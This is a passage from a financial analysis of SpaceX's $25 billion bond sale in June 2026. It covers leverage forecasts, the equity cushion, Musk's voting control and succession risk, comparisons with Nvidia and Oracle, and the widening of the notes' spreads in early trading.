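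S&P's forecast relies on very fast earnings growth. It expected SpaceX's borrowing to reach $132 billion in 2028. If that figure uses the same adjustments as the forecast leverage of 1.2 times, S&P was assuming EBITDA of about $110 billion that year, nearly 17 times the 2025 figure. If earnings grew by half as much, leverage would be well above 2.0 times. The low forecast leverage therefore depends mostly on a large rise in earnings from Starlink and AI, and much less on cautious borrowing by SpaceX.

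This also limits how far lenders can rely on the argument that SpaceX could cut its spending. In 2026 it could have stopped the AI expansion and serviced $34 billion of debt from Starlink's profits. If it stopped in 2028 after borrowing $132 billion, it would still owe the money but would have given up some of the growth that was supposed to repay it.

### The equity cushion

Lenders also took comfort from the value of SpaceX's shares. If a company fails, its lenders must be repaid before shareholders receive anything, so the value of the shares, called the equity cushion, absorbs the first losses. SpaceX's shares were worth around $2 trillion when it sold the June notes, and its debt of about $34 billion was less than 2% of that. If the shares had lost 90% of their value, they would still have been worth almost six times the debt.

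The cushion can also help a company that is not close to failing, because the company can sell new shares to repay its debt. At a value of $2 trillion, SpaceX could have raised $34 billion by selling new shares worth about 1.7% of that. Its IPO had just raised two and a half times its debt.

SpaceX can also pay for acquisitions in shares and keep its cash. On 16 June, four days after its shares began trading, it agreed to buy Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion in stock. Under an earlier agreement, SpaceX could instead have paid $10 billion in cash to drop the purchase, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The number of shares depended on their average price over the seven trading days before the deal closed, so a lower price would have given Anysphere's owners a larger stake in SpaceX.

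This protection shrinks when the share price falls, which is most likely when lenders are worried too. If the AI business disappointed, SpaceX would probably need more money just as its shares lost value. The same $34 billion would equal 17% of the company's value if it were worth $200 billion, and announcing a share sale to repay debt might push the price down further. Before the listing, Johnsen and Shotwell had also told investors that they did not expect to sell more stock, but S&P wrote that SpaceX would need to raise money from both debt and equity markets to cover its deficits.

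The equity cushion was already shrinking as the banks sold the notes. By 23 June the fall in SpaceX's shares had wiped out more than $600 billion of market value, almost 18 times the company's debt. Early investors and employees had to wait before selling most of their shares, and Morningstar's *SpaceX* warned that the stock would face its greatest strain as successive batches became available for sale. On 28 October the shares traded at $144, which was 36% below their June peak but above the $135 listing price, and the cushion was still many times larger than the debt. A fall of that size need not do bondholders much harm, but it gives them an early warning.

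### What investors hoped to gain

Bondholders gain if the rating agencies upgrade SpaceX, because other investors will then usually accept a smaller spread, which raises the price of the existing bonds. John Lloyd, a portfolio manager at Janus Henderson Investors, told Bloomberg that if Musk "accomplishes 75% of what he sets out to do", SpaceX could earn upgrades and look much more like one of the hyperscalers, the technology companies that run the largest data centres. He also thought much of the near-term spending would bring returns "pretty quickly". The rise in AI revenue to $7.6 billion by the third quarter supports his view on timing, though it doesn't yet show that the spending has earned a return.

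S&P Global Ratings groups SpaceX with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle in a webinar announcement, *S&P Ratings' Views on Artificial Intelligence & Hyperscalers*. In August the agency predicted in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) that all six hyperscalers, probably the same group, would have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027. By that standard SpaceX's deficit was no longer exceptional. But Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, unlike SpaceX, had built up large profits before they began spending on this scale.

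Ross Pamphilon of Impax Asset Management, who was considering the notes, was less confident than Lloyd. He saw Starlink as a strong franchise with xAI's heavy cash needs "bolted on", and thought the plans for data centres in space required "a bit of a leap of faith". Moody's was concerned that technical problems or delays with Starship could slow the growth on which the ratings depend. Starship is a large reusable rocket that SpaceX is still developing and needs for its next generation of satellites.

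SpaceX's record suggests that delay is the more likely problem. PitchBook's *SpaceX Update* (2026) tracked 51 SpaceX commitments and found that the company eventually delivered 66%, somewhat short of Lloyd's 75%. Only 17% were on time, and the average delay was 2.2 years. A shareholder can wait two more years for a rocket or a data centre to pay off, but SpaceX must pay interest on the June notes throughout the delay and repay the first $7 billion in 2031.

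## The case against lending on these terms

Investors who criticised the bond sale doubted that interest of 5.35% to 6.65% a year was enough to justify lending to SpaceX for as long as 30 years, because one man controlled the company and it planned to spend the cash it held. Few of them expected it to default soon. In late June it had about three times as much cash as debt, and several critics admired Starlink.

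### Lending against cash already earned

Buyers of investment-grade bonds usually lend against money a company already makes. Michael Campion, a portfolio manager at the American asset manager PGIM, said these investors want to know whether a company can repay its debts, and are used to judging that from actual rather than expected cash flow. Ludovic Subran, chief investment officer at the insurer Allianz, said shareholders might go along to Mars but bondholders only ask where their interest is. Both remarks appear in Chinese in *IPO后又天量发债“惹毛”市场*, an article by 鲍奕龙 (Bao Yilong) on the news site Wallstreetcn.

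SpaceX's capital spending was three times its cash from operations in 2025 and almost ten times in the first quarter of 2026. The bond manager TwentyFour Asset Management called such an imbalance "highly unusual" for a company rated BBB+. The firm also noted that SpaceX gave bond investors no clear guidance on future capital spending.

S&P expected SpaceX to spend more cash than it brought in until 2030, with the deficit rising sharply in 2027 and again in 2028, Advisor Perspectives reports. The first of the June notes fall due in 2031, so on that forecast SpaceX would have only just begun to cover its own spending when it had to repay them. Sal Naro, chief investment officer of Coherence Credit Strategies, thought the rating agencies were giving SpaceX "a lot of leeway" for things that had yet to happen, though he saw a "phenomenal opportunity" for shareholders over the next 10 or 20 years.

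The best counterargument is that Starlink already earns enough to pay the interest. *SpaceX from a bond investor's perspective*, by Nancy Kondelidou, an analyst at the fund manager Liontrust, which decided not to buy the notes, gives the Connectivity segment's 2025 EBITDA as $7.2 billion. The segment spent $4.2 billion on satellites and other equipment, which left about $3 billion before tax, twice the yearly interest on the June notes.

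Lenders could also accept the ratings without believing in Musk's most ambitious plans. TwentyFour reports that S&P left out the Moon and Mars colonies, the data centres in space and SpaceX's plans to make its own chips, because many of them were "not yet quantifiable". S&P did count on rapid growth in SpaceX's business renting out computing power on Earth. By the third quarter that business was bringing in far more revenue, although its customers may be able to end their contracts early.

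Campion's and Subran's objection is therefore weak on the interest but stronger on the $25 billion principal. Repaying that much from Starlink's $3 billion a year would take more than eight years, even if SpaceX paid no interest and spent nothing on AI. SpaceX will have to repay the notes from cash reserves, new borrowing or future profits.

### What a lender can gain and lose

Grant Nachman, founder of Shorecliff Asset Management, told Bloomberg that "the equity market owns the upside, bondholders don't" (republished in Treasury & Risk, 2026). That makes the payoff lopsided for lenders.

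SpaceX sold its ten-year notes at a spread of 1.4 percentage points, so a lender who holds $100 of them earns $1.40 a year more than on a Treasury bond for taking a risk on SpaceX. If the company defaulted and noteholders recovered 40% of their money, a common assumption for unsecured bonds, the lender would lose $60, equal to about 43 years of that extra income. Each $100 note pays at most $14 of extra income over its ten years, so a lender who held many notes like this one would need more than four of them to pay in full to make up for each default.

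The sum leaves out the most important number, which is how likely a default is. A lender who earns $1.40 a year for risking $60 breaks even, roughly, if the chance of default is 2.3% a year. That adds up to about 21% over ten years. The result depends on how much noteholders would recover:

| Recovered in a default | Loss on $100 | Years of extra income lost | Break-even chance of default per year |
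|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $80 | 57 | 1.75% |
| 40% | $60 | 43 | 2.3% |
| 60% | $40 | 29 | 3.5% |

The loss would also depend on when SpaceX defaulted. A lender who had held the note for eight years before a default would already have collected $11.20 of extra income, and could have reinvested it. The lender might recover more than 40%, because Starlink and the launch business would probably still be worth a great deal, or less if SpaceX had by then pledged many of its assets to other lenders.

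None of the sceptics put the chance of default near 21%. TwentyFour thought the risk looked low for now because of SpaceX's cash. *The (A)Iceberg Beneath*, by Subran and colleagues at Allianz, described default risk as "still remote" for technology companies in general. In recent decades, only a few percent of companies rated BBB have defaulted within ten years. If SpaceX is similar, $1.40 a year is good compensation for the risk.

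But a lender could also have bought the bonds of those other companies. The average spread on similarly rated debt was about 1 percentage point, according to Bloomberg's figures, so SpaceX was paying roughly 0.4 points more. That extra interest covers an additional default risk of about 0.7 percentage points a year, again assuming 40% recovery. On these figures, the notes were a bad purchase for anyone who thought SpaceX was at least six or seven percentage points more likely than an average BBB company to default within ten years. Reasonable people could disagree about that in June 2026, since SpaceX had far more cash than most such companies but also far larger spending plans.

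A lender can also lose money without a default, by having to sell after the price has fallen. If the spread on the ten-year notes widened by one percentage point soon after they were issued, $100 of notes would lose about $7 of market value, or five years of the extra income from the spread. The loss would gradually disappear for a lender who could wait for repayment. If investors instead came to see SpaceX as an average BBB company and the spread narrowed by 0.4 points, the notes would gain about $3. By comparison, shares bought for $100 at the listing price were worth $167 at their peak on 16 June.

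Investors could get around the problem by owning some shares as well as the notes, so that they benefit if SpaceX does well. The analysts in Tolomia (2026), *SpaceX's bond boom is giving investors a portfolio headache, analysts warn*, were against this. An investor who holds both is making the same concentrated bet twice, because anything bad enough to threaten the notes would already have hurt the shares.

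Almost every corporate bond has limited upside, not just SpaceX's. Lenders accept this because they are better protected than shareholders when a company does worse than expected. TwentyFour points out that technology companies could earn much less on their AI investments than they hope and still pay their bondholders in full and on time. If AI profits came in at half the expected level, SpaceX's shares could lose half their value, and the company might still make every payment on the June notes. Nachman concluded that investors "have to get paid for the risk", which is an argument for a higher spread rather than for refusing to lend.

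### The dispute over the ratings

Other critics shared Naro's complaint about leeway. SpaceX had been public for six days when Moody's gave it the same rating that Nvidia first received after 16 years as a public company, when Nvidia had positive free cash flow.

Moody's also rated SpaceX two notches above Tesla. Musk runs both companies, so dependence on him does not explain the gap. But they are in different industries, and Moody's counted Starlink's subscriptions in SpaceX's favor, which bring in steadier income than car sales do.

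These comparisons show that SpaceX's rating was unusual, but they are weaker evidence that it was wrong. Nvidia later became one of the most valuable companies in the world, so Moody's may have been too strict with Nvidia rather than too lenient with SpaceX. Musk thought Moody's was also too strict with Tesla.

TwentyFour found that SpaceX's finances did not resemble those of other companies rated BBB+. It considered the ratings "a little too optimistic" and thought the market was treating SpaceX more like a BBB- company. BBB- is two notches lower but still investment grade, so TwentyFour was not predicting a default. However, any downgrade from BBB- would turn the notes into junk.

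The agencies defended their ratings on the grounds that SpaceX's strengths are very hard to copy. Kondelidou lists three that they appear to have relied on: Starlink, the lead in launches and the new AI computing business. Only the first two had a long record, and Moody's itself called the range of returns from the AI expansion uncertain, according to Mealha. The agencies also assumed that SpaceX would cut investment if it had to in order to protect its ratings. They can downgrade the company if it does not, but that would be too late for lenders who have already bought the debt.

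Large investors could read the prospectus and judge the risk for themselves, and the additional 0.4 percentage points suggests that many of them had already discounted the ratings. An overgenerous rating does more harm to people whose money is in funds that buy bonds largely by grade, because those funds would own SpaceX's notes on the agencies' judgement rather than their own.

### Musk's control

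A company's board can usually dismiss its chief executive. BeInCrypto's *$1.75 Trillion SpaceX IPO Hardwires Elon Musk As Single-Point Founder Risk* reports that, under SpaceX's prospectus, removing Musk as chief executive or chairman takes a vote of the Class B shareholders. Musk controls that vote, so in effect only he can remove himself. Class B shares also carry more votes than the Class A shares that the public can buy. BeInCrypto puts his stake at about 42.5% of the company and 83.8% of the votes. Herald Business gives the voting figure as 85.1%, perhaps because it counts the shares at a different date.

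Founders of other technology companies also have shares with extra votes, but Morningstar found that such shares, called Class B, make up a much larger part of all shares at SpaceX than at Alphabet or Meta. Musk has about 5.6 billion Class B shares and 849 million Class A shares.

In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) write that many investors think so highly of Musk that they see this freedom as an advantage, but argue that these admirers should worry too. According to Fortune (2026), Nell Minow, who co-founded the governance consultancy ValueEdge Advisors, said the structure also all but eliminated shareholders' right to sue over breaches of duty.

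Bondholders have no vote, but they benefit when directors or shareholders can stop a chief executive from taking too many risks. At SpaceX, Musk's voting power meant that nobody could be sure of doing so. Moody's wrote that concentrated voting power limited the board's independent oversight. SpaceX told investors that its aim of keeping investment-grade ratings would act as a "guardrail" on future spending, but TwentyFour noted that the company could abandon that policy whenever it chose.

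Musk's pay may also encourage risk-taking. Mark Levine and Thomas DiNapoli, the comptrollers of New York City and New York State, and Marcie Frost, head of the Californian pension fund CalPERS, objected to the arrangements before the listing. Their *Letter to SpaceX* cites press reports that Musk could receive up to 200 million more Class B shares if SpaceX reached a value of $7.5 trillion and established a colony of a million people on Mars. Up to 60.4 million others depended partly on data centres in space. A lender would gain almost nothing from either achievement, but would share the risk of paying for them.

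In February 2026, SpaceX bought xAI, a loss-making company that Musk also controlled, and took on its debts. The deal was good for the lenders to X and xAI, whom SpaceX soon repaid. The risk for SpaceX's own lenders is that Musk might one day use his control to spend its money on rescuing another of his companies.

Musk has more to lose from a default than anyone else. His stake was worth roughly $850 billion when SpaceX sold the notes, so he has a strong reason to keep the company solvent. He has less reason to avoid a downgrade from BBB+ to BBB-, which would lower the price of the notes but might cost shareholders little if SpaceX spent the borrowed money well.

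### Succession

Lenders also had to consider what would happen to SpaceX without Musk. Bao reports that James Dow, a professor at London Business School, thought SpaceX's long-term debt was much less attractive because the company depended heavily on Musk, had no succession plan and was weakly governed. Ross Gerber, co-founder of the investment firm Gerber Kawasaki, also told The Information that SpaceX had no succession plan and that "a good trillion dollars of value is just … Elon". SpaceX did not respond when KEYT, a Californian television station that repeated Gerber's remarks, asked for comment. The company may have an unpublished plan, but lenders could not count on one.

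The problem is more serious for the notes due in 2046 and 2056 than for those due in 2031. Musk turned 55 in June 2026 and would be 85 when the last notes fall due, so buyers of those notes should expect someone else to be running SpaceX by then.

Gerber's own estimate does not support his claim that SpaceX would have "no future" if Musk died. If $1 trillion of SpaceX's $2 trillion value vanished, the remainder would still be about 29 times its debt in June. Starlink's subscribers would probably keep paying their bills, and Gwynne Shotwell, the president, has helped run the company for many years. But SpaceX would find it harder to sell new shares, and the AI expansion depends more on investors' faith in Musk than Starlink does.

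All three agencies listed Musk's control among the constraints on their ratings, according to Asianet Newsable, and Bao reports that Fitch treated dependence on him as a key constraint. If Fitch took off two notches for this, as AllMind AI reported, an investor who starts from BBB+ and marks the company down again for Musk counts the same risk twice, unless they think two notches were too few.

### Investors in the middle

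Many professional investors were undecided. Ross Pamphilon of Impax Asset Management found SpaceX unusually hard to model but considered buying the notes. According to Outlook Business, he said after the sale that the outlook depended on whether Starlink kept growing and whether the AI business got close to covering its own costs before SpaceX ran out of equity to draw on.

Brett Kozlowski, a portfolio manager at GW&K Investment Management, agreed that SpaceX was a "trust me" story. He expected that bondholders would have to put up with a lot of noise in the headlines even if Musk and the company did well. Art Hogan, chief market strategist at B. Riley Wealth, said a buyer had "essentially got to be a believer".

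Kondelidou came closest to buying among the investors who declined. She attended SpaceX's presentation to bond investors and found that it focused on the company's long-term vision, while most such presentations focus on debt and cash. She thought highly of Starlink and the launch business, and believed the contracts with Anthropic and Google made SpaceX less dependent on the success of its own Grok models. But too much of the case relied on businesses that had not yet proved they could make money, and Liontrust decided the notes did not pay enough for that risk. The notes had fallen in price by the time she explained the decision. She thought this probably had more to do with the amount of new debt on the market than with SpaceX's ability to pay, and she expected Liontrust to look at the company again.

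## How the market priced SpaceX beside Nvidia and Oracle

Kondelidou's explanation was plausible, because large technology companies had already sold more bonds in 2026 by June than in all of 2025. Nvidia borrowed $25 billion on 15 June, eight days before SpaceX borrowed the same amount, and lenders charged SpaceX about one percentage point a year more than Nvidia for 30-year debt. Oracle is a closer comparison because its credit rating is similar to SpaceX's and its AI spending also exceeds the cash it brings in.

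### The wave of AI borrowing

The hyperscalers used to pay for data centres mostly from their own earnings, but they began borrowing because their spending was growing faster than their cash from operations. *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout?* (Jackson and Liu, 2026), a JPMorgan Asset Management article, puts the bond sales of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $17 billion in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026. BNP Paribas estimated that hyperscalers' capital spending would reach about $725 billion in 2026, according to Reuters' *Banks get creative and look further afield as AI-fueled debt soars* (2026).

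Two totals for this borrowing circulated widely in June, and they differ by about $71 billion. JPMorgan's bond analysts counted $165 billion, already $27 billion more than in all of 2025, Axios reported. Morgan Stanley counted nearly $236 billion by 31 May, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (Ajmera, 2026).

The gap exists mainly because Morgan Stanley counted AI-related debt worldwide. JPMorgan counted "hyperscalers, data centers and semiconductor financings", and probably only those in the investment-grade market, since *How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit* (2026), from the asset manager Neuberger Berman, uses the figure that way. A worldwide count includes sales such as Amazon's €14.5 billion of bonds in March, the largest ever in the euro corporate market, and Alphabet's record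 sales in yen, sterling and Swiss francs. It may also include junk-rated debt. Since 2025, junk-bond investors have bought about 15 issues backed by data-centre leases, some of which the developers signed before they started building.

*Scale Capital Issuance Extending Duration* (2026), a chart from the Japanese bank MUFG, counts only very large bond sales in dollars.

| Who counted | Amount in 2026 | Up to | What the count covers |
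|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's bond analysts | $165 billion | Before mid-year | Hyperscalers, data centres and chip companies |
| Morgan Stanley | $236 billion | 31 May | AI-related debt worldwide |
| Jackson and Liu | $194 billion | End of June | Corporate bonds of five hyperscalers |
| MUFG | More than $200 billion | 8 July | Very large dollar bond sales by seven technology companies |

The counts overlap, so they can't be added together. Only MUFG's is certain to include the June sales of both Nvidia and SpaceX. Morgan Stanley expected its total to reach almost $570 billion by the end of the year, which would take about $48 billion a month from June, nearly the same as the average for January to May.

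More borrowing can push up spreads even if no borrower becomes riskier. Large investors usually limit how much they lend to one company or industry, and those close to their limits need a higher yield to buy another AI bond. In June, Morgan Stanley thought expectations about supply were the main thing moving bond prices. Bao reports that the hyperscalers' debt, before subtracting cash, also doubled from 0.9 to 1.8 times their earnings in a little over two quarters, which took their leverage above the energy industry's.

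Lenders still had some room for more AI debt. Before the boom, the five largest hyperscalers made up close to 20% of the value of the world's stock markets but only about 3.5% of public investment-grade debt, according to Neuberger Berman. Many bond investors therefore owned little of their debt and wanted more. Bankers who spoke to Reuters at the end of June saw no sign of saturation, although Barclays estimated that AI-related debt was approaching 15% of new investment-grade borrowing in the United States. JPMorgan's research department argued in its midyear outlook, summarised by Fortune (2026), that the hyperscalers were profitable, the debt markets were holding up and the investment cycle would continue.

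SpaceX was one of the few large AI borrowers to which the argument about profits did not apply.

### SpaceX and four other borrowers

In the table, SpaceX's profit and free cash flow figures are for 2025, and Oracle's are for its financial year to 31 May 2026.

| Company | Credit rating | Profit | Free cash flow | Bonds sold in 2026 | Orders | Spread at issue (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
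| SpaceX | BBB+ and BBB | Loss of $4.9 billion | -$14.1 billion | $25 billion | About $89 billion at peak | 175 for 30 years |
| Oracle | BBB range | $17.0 billion | -$23.7 billion | $25 billion | "Record demand" | 137 for 40 years (in 2025) |
| Nvidia | A to AA range | Profitable, on revenue of $216 billion | Over $200 billion expected this financial year | $25 billion | About $85 billion | 65 for 30 years |
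| Alphabet | A to AA range | Profitable | Expected to weaken | About $31.5 billion | Nearly 10 times the amount of its 100-year bond | 120 for 100 years (in sterling) |
| Amazon | A to AA range | Profitable | Expected to weaken | About $54 billion | – | – |

The totals for Alphabet and Amazon come from Quartz (2026) and cover several sales in the United States and Europe, each with its own terms. Alphabet's spread is measured against ten-year British government bonds, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

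Nvidia's bond sale is the closest comparison to SpaceX's because both companies set out to borrow $20 billion, raised the amount to $25 billion when the orders came in, and sold notes due in 2056. Nvidia's 2056 notes pay annual interest of 5.625%, compared with 6.65% for SpaceX's. On its $3.5 billion of 2056 notes, SpaceX pays about $36 million a year more than it would at Nvidia's rate.

Nvidia did not need the money in the way SpaceX did. It had not sold bonds since 2021, when its yearly revenue was about $27 billion, according to the Miami Herald's *Nvidia's $25B bond deal sends investors a clear signal*. It wanted more cash and an up-to-date benchmark for its borrowing costs, according to Reuters' *Nvidia to raise $25 billion in first corporate bond sale* (2026). If Nvidia generates the $200 billion of free cash flow that Wall Street expects this financial year, it will take less than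 seven weeks to generate as much cash as it borrowed.

Nvidia also had unusual credit quality and rarely sold bonds, according to Lauren Wagandt, a portfolio manager at T. Rowe Price, cited in WinBuzzer's *Nvidia Bond Sale Tests AI Debt Demand as Orders Hit $85B* (2026). Investors who wanted new Nvidia bonds could not count on another chance soon. SpaceX's buyers expected it to borrow repeatedly, so they had less reason to hurry.

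Alphabet and Amazon fall between Nvidia and the two BBB companies. They are highly profitable, but AI is using up more and more of their cash. The combined free cash flow of the five largest hyperscalers fell by about 24% in 2025, and Neuberger Berman expected further pressure on all of them in 2026. Alphabet had $100 billion of debt in six currencies by June. It had also raised $84.75 billion by selling ordinary and preferred shares, Mahoning Matters reports, which gave its lenders more protection against losses.

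### Oracle's profits and its cash deficit

Oracle, the American database and cloud company, published its annual results on 10 June, a week before SpaceX received its first credit ratings. Net profit rose 36% to $17.0 billion on revenue of $67.4 billion, both records, according to Oracle (2026). Without one-off investment gains, adjusted earnings per share would have risen 13% instead of 27%.

Oracle's operations brought in $32.0 billion of cash during the year, but its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion, so it must have spent about $56 billion on capital investment, mostly to build data centres for AI customers. Like SpaceX in 2024, Oracle could report a profit because most of that cost would be recorded as depreciation in later years.

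Oracle's deficit was larger than SpaceX's in dollars but smaller relative to its business. Oracle's cash from operations covered 57% of its capital spending, while SpaceX's covered 33% in 2025 and about 10% in the first quarter of 2026. Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in one year to fill the gap.

For a lender, Oracle therefore belongs with SpaceX rather than Nvidia, even though it is profitable. Nvidia could repay its new bonds from a few weeks of cash flow. Oracle, like SpaceX, has to keep raising money until its data centres earn enough to pay for themselves. It has signed contracts for $638 billion of future work with customers including OpenAI, Meta and, by one account, xAI, which SpaceX now owns. If demand for AI computing fell short of expectations, lenders to Oracle and SpaceX would probably suffer together.

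Lenders had changed their minds about Oracle twice in the months before SpaceX's sale. In September 2025 Oracle borrowed $18 billion, drawing orders of nearly $88 billion and paying a spread of 137 basis points on 40-year notes, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025). By January its bonds had been trading like junk bonds for weeks, because investors feared that its AI spending would take years to pay off, if it ever did.

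On Sunday 1 February, Oracle announced that it would raise about $25 billion of equity in 2026 as well as borrowing. The next day it sold $25 billion of bonds to record demand, and its existing bonds and shares rose for most of the session, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026). Lenders had learned that shareholders would provide part of the money Oracle needed, though its business had not changed over the weekend.

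SpaceX had already raised $85.7 billion from shareholders in its IPO. But it did not expect to sell more stock, so lenders had to assume that debt would cover most of any later shortfall.

Investors received Oracle's June results less warmly than the February bond sale. Millward (2026), in *Oracle Q4 Earnings*, found that the scale of Oracle's spending made investors cautious despite record revenue. Oracle planned to spend about $70 billion of its own cash on capital investment in the following year and to raise roughly $40 billion in new finance, according to MarketBeat. Share sales would provide $20 billion of the new finance.

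Oracle reassured its bondholders that it did not expect to issue any more debt in 2026, and that its AI customers had agreed to prepay for or supply $75 billion of equipment themselves. In the quarter after those results, Oracle invested $28 billion, with customers' prepayments covering about $10 billion, and ran a cash deficit of $5 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*. It also completed the $20 billion share sale. SpaceX gave no similar assurance about its borrowing for the rest of the year.

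### Orders and prices on 23 June

When banks sell a new bond, they suggest a spread, known as price talk, and ask investors how much they want to buy. If demand is high, the banks reduce the spread, and investors who find the new one too low cut or withdraw their orders. The final spread is roughly the lowest at which the banks think they can sell the whole issue to the buyers they want.

SpaceX's banks first proposed a spread of about 165 basis points for the ten-year notes and about 200 for the notes due in 2056. They then cut both by roughly a quarter of a percentage point, to 140 and 175. On the $6 billion of ten-year notes, that cut saves SpaceX about $15 million a year.

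It also drove some buyers away. Orders peaked at close to $90 billion but fell to $73 billion by the time the banks set the final terms, Treasury & Risk reports. The widely quoted $89 billion therefore measures interest before the last price cut. The final orders came to 2.9 times the amount on sale, compared with an average of about four times for investment-grade deals in 2026. The Next Web described the orders as more than four times the offering, but it was comparing the peak with a deal of only $20 billion.

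At their peaks, orders were 3.6 times the size of the deal for SpaceX and 3.4 times for Nvidia. This does not show that investors preferred SpaceX, because its banks opened at a spread of about 200 basis points on 30-year notes, more than twice the roughly 90 that Nvidia's banks offered. Order totals are also unreliable because investors who expect to receive only part of what they request often ask for more than they want.

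SpaceX's ten-year notes paid 40 basis points more than the BBB average and about half a percentage point more than those of Intel, which Quartz describes as similarly rated. Intel has had troubles of its own, so investors were charging SpaceX a high rate.

Demand was strongest for the five-year notes, which were the safest, and the banks cut the spread on them further than on the longer notes, to about 106 basis points. Orders for the 20-year and 30-year notes dropped the most, Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports. A five-year lender relies largely on the $100.8 billion SpaceX already had, while a 30-year lender has to trust the businesses that SpaceX will have built with that money.

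Some of the weakness in the long notes had little to do with SpaceX. American investors have less appetite for very long corporate bonds than European pension funds, which use them to match pensions due decades later. As a result, Jackson and Liu found, the hyperscalers also have to pay noticeably more to borrow for longer. Their sales in 2026 had added many long bonds to the market. By MUFG's count, 36% of the money raised in that year's largest technology deals was borrowed for 20 years or more. SpaceX borrowed only 24% of its money for that long, so it relied less than the group did on the part of the market with the weakest demand.

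### The first three days of trading

The June notes fell in price when trading began. Investors who buy a new bond usually hope for a small rise, because the banks tend to set the spread slightly higher than necessary. By Thursday 25 June, two days after the pricing, one large dealer was quoting the 2056 notes at a spread of as much as about 203 basis points, 28 more than at issue. Traders told Bloomberg they could not recall another recent deal whose spread had widened so sharply, according to Advisor Perspectives.

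A bond's duration is the approximate percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. Investors can use it to work out how much money they lose when a spread widens. Duration is higher for longer bonds because the buyer keeps receiving the old, lower interest rate for more years. The 2056 notes had a duration of about 13.

A rise of 28 basis points is 0.28 percentage points, so the loss is 0.28 × 13, or about 3.6%. On $3.5 billion of notes, that is about $127 million. A holder of $1,000 of the notes lost about $36 in two days, roughly two years of the extra interest earned by lending to SpaceX rather than the US government.

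The same method gives much smaller losses on the shorter notes. The table uses the widest spreads reported in the days after the sale, including the five-year figures from Connect CRE. The loss figures exclude any change in Treasury yields.

| Notes due | Spread at issue (basis points) | Spread after the sale | Duration | Loss on $1,000 | Loss on the whole part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 106 | 112 | 4.3 | $3 | $18 million |
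| 2036 | 140 | 160 | 7.5 | $15 | $90 million |
| 2056 | 175 | 203 | 13 | $36 | $127 million |

SpaceX's 2056 notes totaled half as much as its 2031 notes but lost seven times as much. Investors were selling the company's debt mostly because of what might happen after 2031.

Holders of the five parts had together lost about $305 million relative to Treasuries by late Thursday. Bao put the loss at about $400 million by Friday, or 1.6% of the $25 billion. SpaceX lost nothing because it had already received the money and its interest payments were fixed.

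By then the 2046 notes were trading at a spread of 193 basis points and the 2056 notes at 201, compared with an average of 167 for junk bonds rated BB. Some journalists concluded that SpaceX's debt was close to trading as junk despite its investment-grade ratings.

That comparison is unfair to SpaceX because most junk bonds fall due within about ten years, and lenders to almost any company want a higher spread on 20- or 30-year debt. SpaceX's ten-year notes, which are closer in maturity to the typical junk bond, traded at a spread of a little over 160 basis points, just under the BB average. Its five-year notes traded far below that average. Investors were treating SpaceX as one of the weaker investment-grade companies, roughly as TwentyFour had argued when it compared SpaceX to a company rated BBB-.

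Oracle is again the better comparison. After the fall, SpaceX's spreads across maturities were close to Oracle's, according to Advisor Perspectives, and Oracle's longer bonds had also weakened soon after it sold them. Oracle had large profits, while SpaceX had more cash than debt. If lenders had expected SpaceX to keep its cash, they would probably have accepted lower spreads from it than from Oracle. The similar spreads suggest they expected it to spend the money.

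### Why the notes fell

Traders mostly blamed "fast money", meaning hedge funds and others who had bought the notes to resell within days. These buyers order heavily when a deal looks popular. If the price does not rise at once, they try to sell at the same time, and long-term investors can wait for a better price before buying. This explanation fits the speed of the fall and the $17 billion of orders lost before pricing. Credit default swaps on SpaceX also began to trade actively that week, giving investors a new way to bet against the company or protect themselves. Some may have sold notes as part of those trades.

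But selling by short-term buyers should end within a few weeks. If it had been the main cause, the notes would probably have recovered by August, and they did not.

The size of the deal is another possible cause. SpaceX borrowed the extra $5 billion during the busiest June on record for US investment-grade borrowing. Sales reached $180 billion by 24 June, above the previous June record of $169 billion, set in 2020. Nvidia and SpaceX together accounted for more than a quarter of the $180 billion. Mark Dowding, chief investment officer for fixed income at RBC BlueBay, wrote that bondholders had evidently concluded that SpaceX would issue much more debt on its way to making a profit.

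Nvidia's bond sale is a rough test of how much supply mattered, because Nvidia sold the same amount, with the same late increase, in the same month. Advisor Perspectives reports that spreads on Nvidia's long bonds had widened by 8 basis points, while Bao reports 11 or 12. The spread on SpaceX's 2056 notes widened by 28 at worst. If a $25 billion sale in a crowded market widens a strong borrower's spreads by as much as Nvidia's widened, supply explains between a quarter and a half of SpaceX's widening, and other causes explain at least 16 basis points.

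That calculation may exaggerate how badly SpaceX did, because spreads on risky bonds normally move by more basis points than spreads on safe ones when investors become nervous. Nvidia's 30-year spread rose from 65 basis points to between 73 and 77, an increase of 12% to 18%. The spread on SpaceX's notes rose by about the same proportion, 16%, from 175 to 203, although the increase took two days and Nvidia's took well over a week. Spreads on Alphabet's long bonds had narrowed since their sale in February.

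SpaceX's falling share price is a less convincing explanation for the notes' losses after the sale. The shares fell 16% on Monday 22 June, the day before the banks priced the notes, so buyers already knew about the drop. The shares were largely stable for the next few days, while the notes fell. The earlier drop may still have made lenders more cautious. On Friday, investors sold more chipmakers' shares, and there was a report that OpenAI might postpone its own listing.

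Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, had expected the notes to weaken, but not by so much. He thought the cause was a "perfect storm" of the loss of more than $600 billion in market value, the larger deal and uncertainty about how to price such an unusual company.

The five-year notes hardly moved, while the longest ones fell furthest, even before accounting for the greater effect of duration on their prices. Doubt about SpaceX's credit best explains this difference. A rush of sellers with no view on the company might have pushed down the prices of all five parts, and investors who feared a default in the near future would have sold the five-year notes too. Investors seem to have been worried about how much SpaceX would spend and borrow over the following decade.

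### July and August

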